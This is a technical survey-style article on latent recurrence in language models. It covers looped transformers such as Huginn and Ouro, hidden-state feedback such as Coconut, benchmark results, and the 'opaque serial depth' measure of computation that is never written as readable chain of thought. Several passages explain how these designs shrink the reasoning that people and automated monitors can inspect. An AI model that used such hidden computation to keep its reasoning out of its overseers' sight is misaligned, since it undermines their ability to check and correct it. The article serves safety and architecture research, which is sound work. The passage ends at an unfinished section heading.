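# Latent recurrence and the end of fixed computation per token in frontier language models

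## Fixed computation per token and what written reasoning adds

Latent recurrence is a family of designs in which a language model feeds internal results back through layers that have already run, without first turning them into text. Almost all large language models are transformers, and a standard transformer sends the text through a fixed stack of layers once for every word or word fragment it produces. This limits how many calculations it can do in sequence each time. Developers have worked around the limit by training models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Each written step becomes input for the next. Latent recurrence also works around the limit, but it leaves less reasoning for people to read. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm among safety researchers in September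 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used one such design in its model Astra.

### From text to the next token

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, for example. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) analyzes this model part by part. The model first looks up each token in its embedding table, which has a row of 1,152 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That row becomes the first hidden state at the token's position. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that represents a position inside the model, and each layer updates it.

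Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, brings in information from elsewhere in the text. The layer computes a query from the hidden state at the current position and compares it with a key for each position it can look back to. It then sums the value vectors from those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better, and uses the result to update the current hidden state. The second part, a small feed-forward network called the MLP, processes each position separately. It expands the hidden state's 1,152 numbers to 6,912, applies a nonlinear function and compresses them back to 1,152. After the last layer, the model scores the final hidden state against all 262,144 vocabulary entries. It converts the scores to probabilities, and a sampling step draws one token. A forward pass is one such run, from the input tokens to a prediction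 of the next token.

The software appends the new token to the text and runs the model again. The keys and values of the earlier tokens have not changed, so the software stores them in the KV cache and does new computation only for the newest position.

When a model trains on known text, every token is already available, so it can process all positions at once, one layer after another. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Fabien Roger attributes the training efficiency of transformers to this parallelism, which some forms of latent recurrence sacrifice.

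### The way back to layer one

Attention can carry information far across the text, but only upwards through the layers. The keys and values in layer 10 are computed from layer 9's hidden states at the current and earlier positions. In a 26-layer model, whatever layer 20 computes at one position is therefore available to layers 21 to 26 at that position and all later ones, but layers 1 to 20 cannot use it at any position.

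*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) draws the model as a grid of layers and positions and points out that a written token is the only path from a late layer to an early one. The model looks up the sampled token in its embedding table and feeds the result into layer 1 of the next pass. This path is narrow, because a choice among 262,144 tokens carries at most 18 bits, while a hidden state of 1,152 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 18,432 bits.

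Suppose someone asks a model when Obama's wife was born and wants only the date. Some layer has to produce the name Michelle Obama, and a later layer has to supply her date of birth. If the layers that could supply the date come before the ones that find the name, the model can't answer, even though it has both facts. If it writes the name down first, it can use all its layers again to find the date. A commenter on the post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* reports informally testing questions of this type. Models did about equally badly with no written reasoning and with a row of dots in its place, and much better when they could write out the intermediate name, which is consistent with this explanation.

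The post discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model to produce meaningless filler tokens (dots) before its answer. The model had to determine whether any of up to 364 triplets of numbers summed to zero, and it learned to spread the checking over the filler positions. Those positions let it do more work in parallel but didn't give it more layers, since a dot takes no result back to layer 1. According to a reply in the same discussion, more parallel room may let a model complete a step in three layers that would otherwise have needed more, so filler can also help with some serial problems, up to the limit set by the number of layers.

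Roger estimates the number of serial steps by multiplying the number of layers by the number of tokens generated, assuming the tokens are meaningful. A 26-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle perform 26,000 serial steps. Roger calls this an overestimate, since most tokens in a chain of thought hold no useful intermediate result. If one token in ten does, writing 4,000 tokens still multiplies the number of serial steps by 400.

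Earlier proofs, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) build on in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, show that transformers of constant depth and finite precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ without a chain of thought. Roughly, these are the problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input grows. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues stress in the companion page to their work on serial scaling that making the model wider does not help. They write that a model that generates more tokens for larger problems *may* get beyond TC⁰, but whether a particular trained model does so is a separate question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite planning a series of actions under uncertainty as a problem that ordinary algorithms can solve in reasonable time but that shallow circuits, those of logarithmic depth, cannot if widely believed conjectures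 hold.

All of these results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't show how much a particular model can do in one pass on a fifty-word question.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure called *opaque serial depth* in March 2026. It is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a token in the chain of thought.

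The definition uses circuits because "layer" is a loose term, although counting layers would be simpler. It is unclear whether a normalisation step should count as a layer, or whether attention should count for more than a plain matrix multiplication. A circuit breaks a calculation into gates, each of which performs a simple operation on one or two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so work done in parallel adds no extra depth. For example, summing *n* numbers has depth ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ (the brackets mean rounding up), because gates can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. A sum over 1,152 numbers has depth 11.

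The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make any function look shallow. To measure *opaque* depth, one marks certain points as interpretable, cuts every path there, and takes the length of the longest remaining piece. Finding the shallowest circuit is intractable in general, so the published figures are upper bounds.

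Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of sequential computation that doesn't pass through written text. In a standard transformer, each written token ends such a chain, so a whole answer has the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass at full context length, however long its chain of thought. Written reasoning increases the total serial depth without increasing the opaque serial depth.

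The measure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation with its own version of the measure, accepts a token as a break in the path under three conditions: the model first learned to produce such tokens from human text or other media that people can understand, nobody has since added new symbols or vectors to its output, and nobody has modified it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. An advantage of this definition is that it can be applied before training begins, but it also means that a chain of thought that has drifted into gibberish during training still counts as interpretable.

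Redwood Research gives an approximation for a standard transformer:

opaque serial depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

Each logarithm stands for a sum that the layer computes. Three sums run over the hidden state, on the way into attention, out of it and into the MLP. A fourth runs over the width of the MLP, which the formula takes to be four times the hidden size, so it needs two more gates than each of those three. Comparing a query with a key requires a sum over about 128 numbers, which takes seven gates, and combining the values requires a sum over all the positions in the text. Smaller operations use another eight gates, and 2 + 7 + 8 gives the 17.

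OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, a hidden size of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens. The formula gives 96 × (4 × 14 + 11 + 17) = 96 × 84 = 8,064 gates. Context length has little effect on the result, which would be 8,928 with a context of about a million tokens.

Some authors count layers instead. In an earlier essay, *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight*, Roger counts the matrix multiplications that must run in sequence and puts GPT-3's total in the hundreds. Counting two sequential multiplications by weight matrices in each layer's attention and two in its MLP gives 384.

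| Unit | What counts as one step | GPT-3, one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | attention and MLP together | 96 |
| Serial operation | one matrix multiplication | about 400 |
| Gate | one simple function of at most two numbers | 8,064 |

Step counts can't be compared unless they use the same unit. A calculation of 2,000 serial steps would take GPT-3 about 21 forward passes if each step is a layer, but a quarter of one pass if each step is a gate.

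The measured depth of a model also depends on what counts as a gate. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 gates by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts. Redwood Research gets 1,954 for the same model because its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and so can merge several operations into one. The approximation above gives a similar figure, 1,976. Ratios within one method are safer to use than absolute numbers. By the hand count, Gemma 3 27B is 11,662 gates deep, only 2.6 times as deep as the 1B model, although it has about 27 times as many parameters.

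### Three departures from the single pass

Per-token depth is the number of layer applications that must happen one after another to produce one token. In an ordinary transformer, it equals the number of layers. There are three ways to change this depth, with very different effects on the bound.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of layers several times for each token. If the loop count is fixed, the serial depth per token is still bounded by the depth of one loop times the loop count, plus any layers outside the loop. GPT-3 with its whole stack run four times would have an opaque serial depth of roughly 32,000 gates before it had to write a token. A looped model need not be deeper than an ordinary one. Redwood Research gives the example of a 120-layer model rebuilt as two runs through 60 layers.

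The post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a problem with how the KV cache is handled. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but keeps only five cache slots, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When loop 1 runs for the next token, it reads what loop 6 stored. A late result thus reaches an early loop without becoming text, and over many tokens such a path can grow as long as the text itself, even if the tokens are filler. A fixed loop count therefore guarantees bounded depth only if early loops cannot read the cached results of later ones.

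The loop count can also vary from token to token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) lists several stopping rules. The Universal Transformer, an early looped design, adds up a halting score after each loop and stops when the total passes a threshold, while other models stop when another loop would barely change the hidden state. The architecture does not set a single depth in these models. The developer sets the maximum, and Redwood Research recommends tracking the greatest depth a model reaches in practice.

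In hidden-state feedback, a form of recurrence across tokens, a late hidden state becomes input to the next position, so the path from the last layer back to the first no longer runs through a sampled token. Coconut, a method from Meta, uses the final hidden state as the next input embedding. Each step adds a full forward pass to this opaque path, so its depth grows with the length of the reasoning. A thousand steps in a model of GPT-3's dimensions would give a depth of about eight million gates.

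Some states that move from token to token add less depth than others. In a classic recurrent layer, the state passes to the same layer at the next position and never to a lower layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the longest path grows with layers *plus* tokens instead of layers *times* tokens. Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, adds even less because its updates are linear in the state, which allows an equivalent parallel calculation. Redwood Research counts only a moderate increase in depth for Mamba.

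The literature often calls looping "vertical" and recurrence across positions "horizontal". Zhu and colleagues use the terms this way, as does *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), but *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) uses "horizontal" for ordinary written reasoning.

Safety researchers care about the bound because any chain of reasoning that exceeds it has to pass through text that people and automatic monitors can read. Korbak and colleagues leave open, however, whether the most serious harms require that much reasoning.

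## Looped transformers: running the same layers several times

Looped transformers appeared a year after the original 2017 transformer. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the usual stack of different layers with a single block applied repeatedly. They wanted to fix a weakness of the standard transformer, which can learn to copy strings but often fails on strings longer than those in its training data. They suspected that training a fixed stack of distinct layers does little to favor operations that can be repeated. The Universal Transformer still processes all positions at once, but at every step it adds numbers that encode the position and the step, then applies the same attention and the same small network.

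Because every step of a Universal Transformer uses the same weights, the number of steps can change after training. The model can therefore take more steps on longer inputs, while an ordinary transformer has only the layers it was trained with. Dehghani and colleagues show that the Universal Transformer is Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle carry out any computation, but only if the number of steps can grow with the input and there is enough memory. With a fixed number of steps, it is an ordinary transformer whose layers all have the same weights.

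After training on strings of 40 digits, the looped model copied 91% of the characters correctly in strings of 400 digits, against 53% for a standard transformer. But it copied only 35% of the strings without an error, and got only 2% of the answers entirely right on addition.

In the version that uses a halting score, each position stops separately. On questions about short stories, this version averaged 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three. When predicting the last word of a passage, it averaged 8.2 steps and had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 142. Versions with exactly eight and nine steps had perplexities of 202 and 239, so extra steps alone don't explain the better result. On translation, halting made the results slightly worse.

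Later designs often dropped learned halting, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026). An experiment in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* shows one problem with it. A Universal Transformer with learned halting had to tell whether one point in a network could be reached from another. It barely increased its number of steps as the problems got harder, and its answers were no better than chance once the route was eight or more links long.

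### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, brought looping to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, which they named Huginn. It has only eight layers with weights of their own. Two opening layers (the prelude, *P*) process the text, four core layers (*R*) run repeatedly, and two closing layers (the coda, *C*) turn the result into a prediction:

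e = P(x),  sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r,  p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text, r is the loop count and p is the list of probabilities for the next token. The starting state s₀ is random noise. At the start of each loop, a learned matrix combines sᵢ₋₁, the result of the previous loop, with e, the output of the opening layers. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

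Geiping and colleagues explain why the core receives e on every loop by comparing the process to gradient descent, which finds the minimum of a function through many small steps. Each step needs both the current guess and the data. If the data came in only at the start, the result would depend entirely on the starting point. The random starting state also trains the model to reach similar results from different starting points. When they restarted the trained model from different noise, its hidden states followed similar paths.

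The loop count is also random during training. For each small batch of text, τ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean log(32) − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2. The loop count is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean exp(τ), and it averages about 32. Most draws are lower and a few are much higher, so the model has to produce usable predictions at many depths. To save memory, backpropagation covers only the last eight loops.

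Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 795 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics. The scores below, in percent, come from the version of their paper that they presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. All five tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25%.

| Loops | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | MMLU (exam subjects) | SciQ (science facts) |
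|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 49.1 | 28.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 65.1 | 35.2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 92.1 |
| 16 | 69.5 | 37.7 | 64.7 | 31.3 | 93.9 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 93.5 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first eight loops, and on these tests loops 17 to 32 add less than a point. Arithmetic needs more loops. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that the model solves with written working, the score rises from zero at one loop to about 42% at 32. The model also benefits from more loops when the prompt contains more worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, Geiping and colleagues found that the gains stop after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, after about 20 with one, and after about 32 with 25 to 50.

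To separate the effect of looping from that of the data, Huginn's developers trained a second model with the same number of parameters that passes through the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn scored 10.2% on GSM8K and the single-pass model 2.2%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall, the scores were closer, at 80.6% and 73.2%. The single-pass model does far less computation per token, so this comparison shows what looping adds to a given set of weights, but not whether looping is the best use of the computation. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training a standard model with 32 billion parameters on the same amount of text. One such model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 59.5% on MMLU after 800 billion tokens, nearly twice Huginn's score, though Huginn was slightly ahead on GSM8K. This comparison is only rough because the two models learned from different data.

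Huginn can also vary its loop count from token to token without being trained to. It stops looping when another loop barely changes the probabilities for the next token. With this rule, it averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Huginn can also share cache slots between loops with little loss in quality, which lets early loops on the next token use results from late loops on the current one.

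### Ouro

ByteDance's Ouro models followed in October 2025. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. ByteDance trained both on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as were used for Huginn.

Ouro's design is simpler than Huginn's. It has no separate opening or closing layers and loops its entire stack, so the update is hᵢ = S(hᵢ₋₁), where S is the whole stack and h₀ is the token embeddings. The input enters only once, at the start. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger one has 48, so four loops give them per-token depths of 96 and 192 layers. The developers used eight loops for the first 3 trillion tokens, but cut the number to four after training became unstable.

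Zhu and colleagues compare the two models with larger standard ones, including Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which trained on 36 trillion tokens. These are the scores of the base models, before any fine-tuning as reasoning models:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
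| GSM8K (word problems) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro roughly matches models about three times its size. Its lead is greatest in competition mathematics, but its last training stage included many questions with worked solutions, so looping may not account for all of that lead. The models are also closer in computation than in size, because running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation per token as running a standard model with 10 billion parameters. Ouro does save memory, because it has fewer weights to store.

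The developers also fine-tuned "Thinking" versions on written reasoning, which both loop and write a chain of thought. The 2.6B version scores slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on olympiad problems from OlympiadBench (76.4% to 75.3%), but well below it on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition (50.3% to 66.7%), and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (52.7% to 59.1%).

Experiments with much smaller models help explain where the gains come from. Zhu and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models to memorize invented biographies, and both kinds stored about two bits per parameter, so looping didn't help them hold more facts. Looping did improve scores on nested arithmetic problems that the models had to answer without written working. On the hardest set, a two-layer model scored 7.5% when its layers were run once and 78.0% when they were run six times. A standard model with twelve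 different layers, which does the same amount of computation as the two layers run six times, scored 34.8%. The extra passes seem to help a model combine information it has stored, which fits with the several serial steps needed to answer questions like the one about the birth date of Obama's wife.

Ouro's exit gate is a small learned component that estimates, after each loop, the probability that the model should stop there. The stopping rule works like the Universal Transformer's, and the operator can change the threshold without retraining. Further training teaches the gate to continue only when another loop would improve the prediction. With this training, the model scored about 66% on MMLU using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.4% using all four. A simpler rule, which stops when the hidden state changes little, came within one or two points of the trained gate. However, the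 released code doesn't save computation by stopping early. According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, it runs all four loops and then selects which one supplies the output.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, uses a more modest version of the same design. According to Raschka, it runs a stack of 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44 layers per token. Its developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, also apply the same layers repeatedly, but they are small puzzle solvers, not language models.

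### What happens inside the loops

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that the looped models it studied mostly repeat much the same computation on each pass to improve the result, rather than using each pass as a different stage of one long computation. It covered Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, a Llama model that other researchers had converted to looping after ordinary training, and Parcae, a looped model with 770 million parameters. Most of the measurements used 256 problems from GSM8K.

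Earlier research had divided a standard transformer's forward pass into stages. Attention mixes information across tokens, most strongly in the early layers. The middle layers then form the most useful representations, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues measured each stage separately by calculating how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens, training simple classifiers to read answers from the hidden states, and applying the model's output step early to see how good its prediction already was.

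In Ouro, a single loop resembles a complete pass through a Llama model. The last layers of one loop bring the hidden state close to a prediction of the next token, and the first layers of the next loop partly undo this. In the converted Llama model, the opening and closing layers handle the first and last stages of a pass, while the loop repeats the middle ones. Huginn's attention matches no standard model that the researchers know of. They attribute this to the way it rescales the hidden state in every layer. Its loops still improve the content of the hidden state, since the classifiers' accuracy rises steeply for about ten loops, then levels off.

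They also tested whether the hidden states settle down by running each model for 128 loops and measuring how far the earlier states were from the last one. In Huginn, the converted Llama model and Parcae, the distance shrinks quickly as the models approach a cycle in which each loop ends with the same state it started from. At that point, each layer receives the same input as in the previous loop and produces the same output, though the outputs still differ from layer to layer. Attention also settles, because it is computed from these repeating states with the same weights. Ouro's stages repeat in each loop too, but its hidden state keeps drifting.

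Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens in Huginn reach a fixed state. Geiping and colleagues found some exceptions. The state of some tokens, such as the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, keeps orbiting from loop to loop. The state of others moves steadily in one direction, which they suggest the model could use to count its loops.

Much of the difference between Huginn and Ouro may come from how the input enters. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights and compared feeding in the input at every loop with feeding it in only once. The state never settled in models that received the input only once, but it did in most that received it at every loop, except those with Ouro's arrangement of normalization steps. A model that receives the input at every loop can keep only part of its old state, so differences between successive states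 tend to shrink.

Once a looped model's hidden state has settled, further loops increase the per-token depth but repeat a computation the model has already done. A count of layer applications can therefore overstate how many useful serial steps the model takes.

### More loops than in training

The software that runs a looped model can usually set any loop count. tomg-group-umd's *Huginn-0125*, the model card for Huginn, reports that fewer than four loops give very coarse answers and that scores improve up to about 64 loops if the prompt contains enough material to reason about. Beyond that, more loops generally do no harm but bring no further gains. A user could run 1,000 loops, for a depth of 4,004 layers per token, but most of those loops would not improve the answer.

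Ouro gets worse when it runs for more than its four loops. Zhu and colleagues report that between four and eight loops, the 1.4B base model falls only from 67.5% to 64.5% on MMLU, while the 2.6B Thinking model falls from 76.4% to 39.3% on OlympiadBench. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a set of test records on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers the 1.4B model at up to twenty loops. Its GSM8K score is 79.0% at four loops, 70.7% at eight, 10.8% at sixteen and 1.7% at twenty. By twenty loops, its answers degenerate into repetition and don't end.

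Blayney and colleagues link this difference to whether the hidden state settles. They trained versions of a small Parcae model that differed only in how much of the old state carries over into the next loop. Training used about eight loops on average and never more than sixteen. The version that kept a quarter of the old state predicted equally well far beyond sixteen loops. The version that kept all of it predicted less well outside the training range, and the stages within each loop drifted from their usual pattern. Stability can keep extra loops from making predictions worse, but it doesn't mean that the model uses them. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling into a fixed state helps or restricts reasoning.

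The evidence that extra loops help is clearer in small algorithmic tasks. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified model to tell which points in a network are connected, using three loops on chains of four points. With six loops, the model solved chains of sixteen points perfectly. With fewer it missed connections, and with more it reported connections that didn't exist.

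Their analysis explains both failures. Each loop triples the number of times information has passed between neighboring points, from 27 after three loops to 729 after six, and long chains need many such steps. Three loops aren't quite enough even for some training examples, so the weights that minimize the average error mix in a uniform guess that treats all pairs of points alike. After t loops, the part of the signal that depends on the network of points has been multiplied by γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2), where γ is slightly below 1. The exponent is 13 after three loops, 364 after six and 1,093 after seven, so the uniform guess hardly matters at the training depth but eventually outweighs that signal. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work.

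This model lacks several parts of a real transformer, including the feed-forward network, so the formula doesn't carry over directly to Huginn or Ouro. In a fuller model, the result also depends partly on chance. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports repeated training runs on binary addition. Some looped models stayed accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, while others with the same design failed soon after the training lengths. Standard transformers failed consistently. Developers therefore can't tell from a model's design and loop count how much extra depth it can use, and have to test each trained model.

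## Carrying hidden states from one token to the next

A looped transformer normally starts again from the text at every new token, so the computation it does without writing out intermediate steps does not get deeper as the answer gets longer. Feeding the hidden state from each token into the next makes this computation deeper by about one forward pass per token.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, taught GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to reason with hidden states instead of tokens. They called the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". The model switches between a language mode, in which it works like any transformer, and a latent mode, in which it samples no tokens and the last hidden state at one position becomes the input embedding at the next. A special marker after the question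 starts latent mode, and another ends it after a fixed number of steps, so that the model can start writing. Letting a small classifier decide when to stop worked about as well as fixing the number of steps.

The model first learns to write out full worked solutions in ordinary text. The trainers then replace the first written step with one or two latent steps, then the first two written steps, and so on until no written reasoning remains. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so it rewards latent steps for helping the model predict that text, not for encoding the written steps they replaced. Training is slow because the latent steps must be computed one after another.

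Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles. ProntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. ProsQA, which they built themselves, describes a network of made-up categories, such as "lempus" and "grimpus", with many dead ends, and the model has to find the path that leads to the right one. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
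|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same staged training, filler tokens in place of latent steps | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Coconut needed far fewer tokens per problem than written reasoning. Counting its six latent steps as tokens, it used 8.2 against 25.0 on GSM8K, 9.0 against 92.5 on ProntoQA, and 14.2 against 49.4 on ProsQA. But on GSM8K, the only one of the three that resembles ordinary mathematics, it scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning.

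Its largest gain, on ProsQA, is weaker evidence for hidden-state feedback than its result on GSM8K, where replacing filler tokens with latent steps added ten points. On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues interrupted the latent steps and made the model write its next move. After one latent step, it spread its probability over several categories, with 33% on the most likely one. After two, it put 87% on a category that descended from a different branch. They compare this to breadth-first search, in which a program follows several paths at once. However, the model with filler tokens did almost as well on ProsQA, and filler tokens carry no hidden state back to the first layer. Hao and colleagues concede that computing capacity may not be the limiting factor on the two logic tasks.

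The row without stages shows that Coconut depends on written reasoning during training, since a model trained on latent steps from the start did no better than one that answered immediately. Researchers have since rebuilt Coconut on larger models, up to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

### Feedback alongside written text

Coconut and its direct successors add latent steps after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), these methods are hard to scale because they have to run the latent steps one at a time. Several designs from 2026 instead introduce feedback during pretraining, keeping the written tokens and passing a hidden state along with them. During training, they approximate this feedback with a few passes,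 each over the whole text at once.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, published one such design in August 2026, with most of the work done at Microsoft. The model samples a token as usual. It then combines the token's embedding e with the last hidden state h from the previous position to form the next input u:

u = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token sets how much of each part gets through. Wang and colleagues chose this form because they feared that a model given a plain sum would learn to ignore the hidden state, though a small test showed no sign of that. The two extra multiplications add less than 1% to the computation needed to produce a token.

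They trained models with 1 billion parameters and 24 layers on up to 400 billion tokens. The table gives scores in percent after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests with three attempts per problem. The first three columns use the same weights. In the third, the model also reads the prompt a second time, with feedback.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Standard, 400B tokens | Standard, 1T tokens |
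|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

Switching feedback on in the same model adds between 0.7 and 3.6 points. The comparison with standard transformers is less direct, because the extra passes made this training run use as much compute as an ordinary one on 600 billion tokens. A standard transformer trained with that much compute would fall somewhere between the last two columns. Before instruction tuning, feedback didn't consistently help on MATH-500.

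With feedback on, the base model also often reached its answer in fewer tokens when the prompt had no worked examples. This would be expected if the hidden state held some of the intermediate results. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuning data, which ordinary models had written step by step, taught the model to write out every step again.

It isn't clear which hidden state is best to carry. In *T^2MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) send the state from one middle layer to another and report that this often beats recurrence through the full stack. Wang and colleagues see no reason to expect one variant to outperform the others, and say they lacked the resources to compare the variants at scale.

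### Microsoft's thought tokens

A model can also combine feedback with extra steps that produce no text. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, September 2026) builds on the design in *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026), which feeds the final hidden state from one token into the layers that process the next, both directly and through the keys and values that attention reads. *Trading Depth for Time* adds a "thought token", which has no text, after each written token. Its input is the hidden state that the model has just computed, which goes through all the layers once more before the model predicts the next word. The result then feeds into the next written token.

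They tested the idea on models of 16 and 20 layers, with 0.8 and 1.3 billion parameters. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of unseen text; lower values are better. The table gives parameter counts relative to the standard 16-layer model.

| Model | Layers run per written token | Parameters | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 16 layers | 16 | 1.00 | 0.818 |
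| Standard, 32 layers | 32 | 1.92 | 0.798 |
| 16 layers, looped twice | 32 | 1.00 | 0.804 |
| Feedback, 16 layers | 16 | 1.04 | 0.798 |
| Feedback, 32 layers | 32 | 2.00 | 0.780 |
| Feedback, 16 layers, one thought token | 32 | 1.04 | 0.783 |

Feedback alone matched a standard model twice as deep and took about half as long to produce a token. Adding one thought token gave 83% of the improvement from doubling the feedback model's layers, and 95% in the 20-layer version. Microsoft's web page for the paper, Shen (2026), gives 67% and 81%, probably because of a change in training. The models in the table were trained with either no thought token or one, chosen at random. A 16-layer model that always had one scored 0.786, which works out to 67%.

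The feedback models in the table used more training computation than standard models of the same depth. When Huang and colleagues matched training computation, the standard double-depth model was ahead of the thought-token model on the smallest budget (0.769 against 0.783) and only just ahead on the largest (0.717 against 0.718). The looped model was ahead of the thought-token model on the smallest budget but behind it on the largest, at 0.729.

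They also cut the link from the thought token to the next written token and changed nothing else. The score worsened from 0.783 to 0.792. Part of the gain therefore comes from carrying the state across tokens, not from the extra pass through the layers.

Using more than two thought tokens brought no further gain. Models that always used two, three or four all scored 0.779, and a model trained with up to two got worse when it ran with three or four. Huang and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they leave open whether the results carry over to reasoning or to larger models.

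### The Recurrent Looped Transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, a technical report dated September 12, splits the model into an encoder and a decoder, each with 48 layers. The encoder can process all known tokens at once. The decoder then processes the tokens in order, carrying forward its final hidden state and a cache of its own keys and values for the most recent tokens. Despite its name, the design belongs with hidden-state feedback because its depth grows with the length of the text. Each token takes 96 layer applications, and after *t* tokens the recurrent path has gone through 48*t* decoder layers, or 48,000 after a thousand tokens.

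Zhang's decoder carries its hidden state through every token of the prompt as well as the tokens it writes, so a long document would produce a deep chain of computation that isn't written out as text before the model wrote its first word. The full-bandwidth transformer usually reads the prompt in one ordinary pass and starts feedback when it begins to write.

The report describes a design and gives no results to show whether it works better. Zhang writes that gains in reasoning, efficiency on real hardware and reinforcement learning at scale "remain to be established".

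### Tokens without a human meaning

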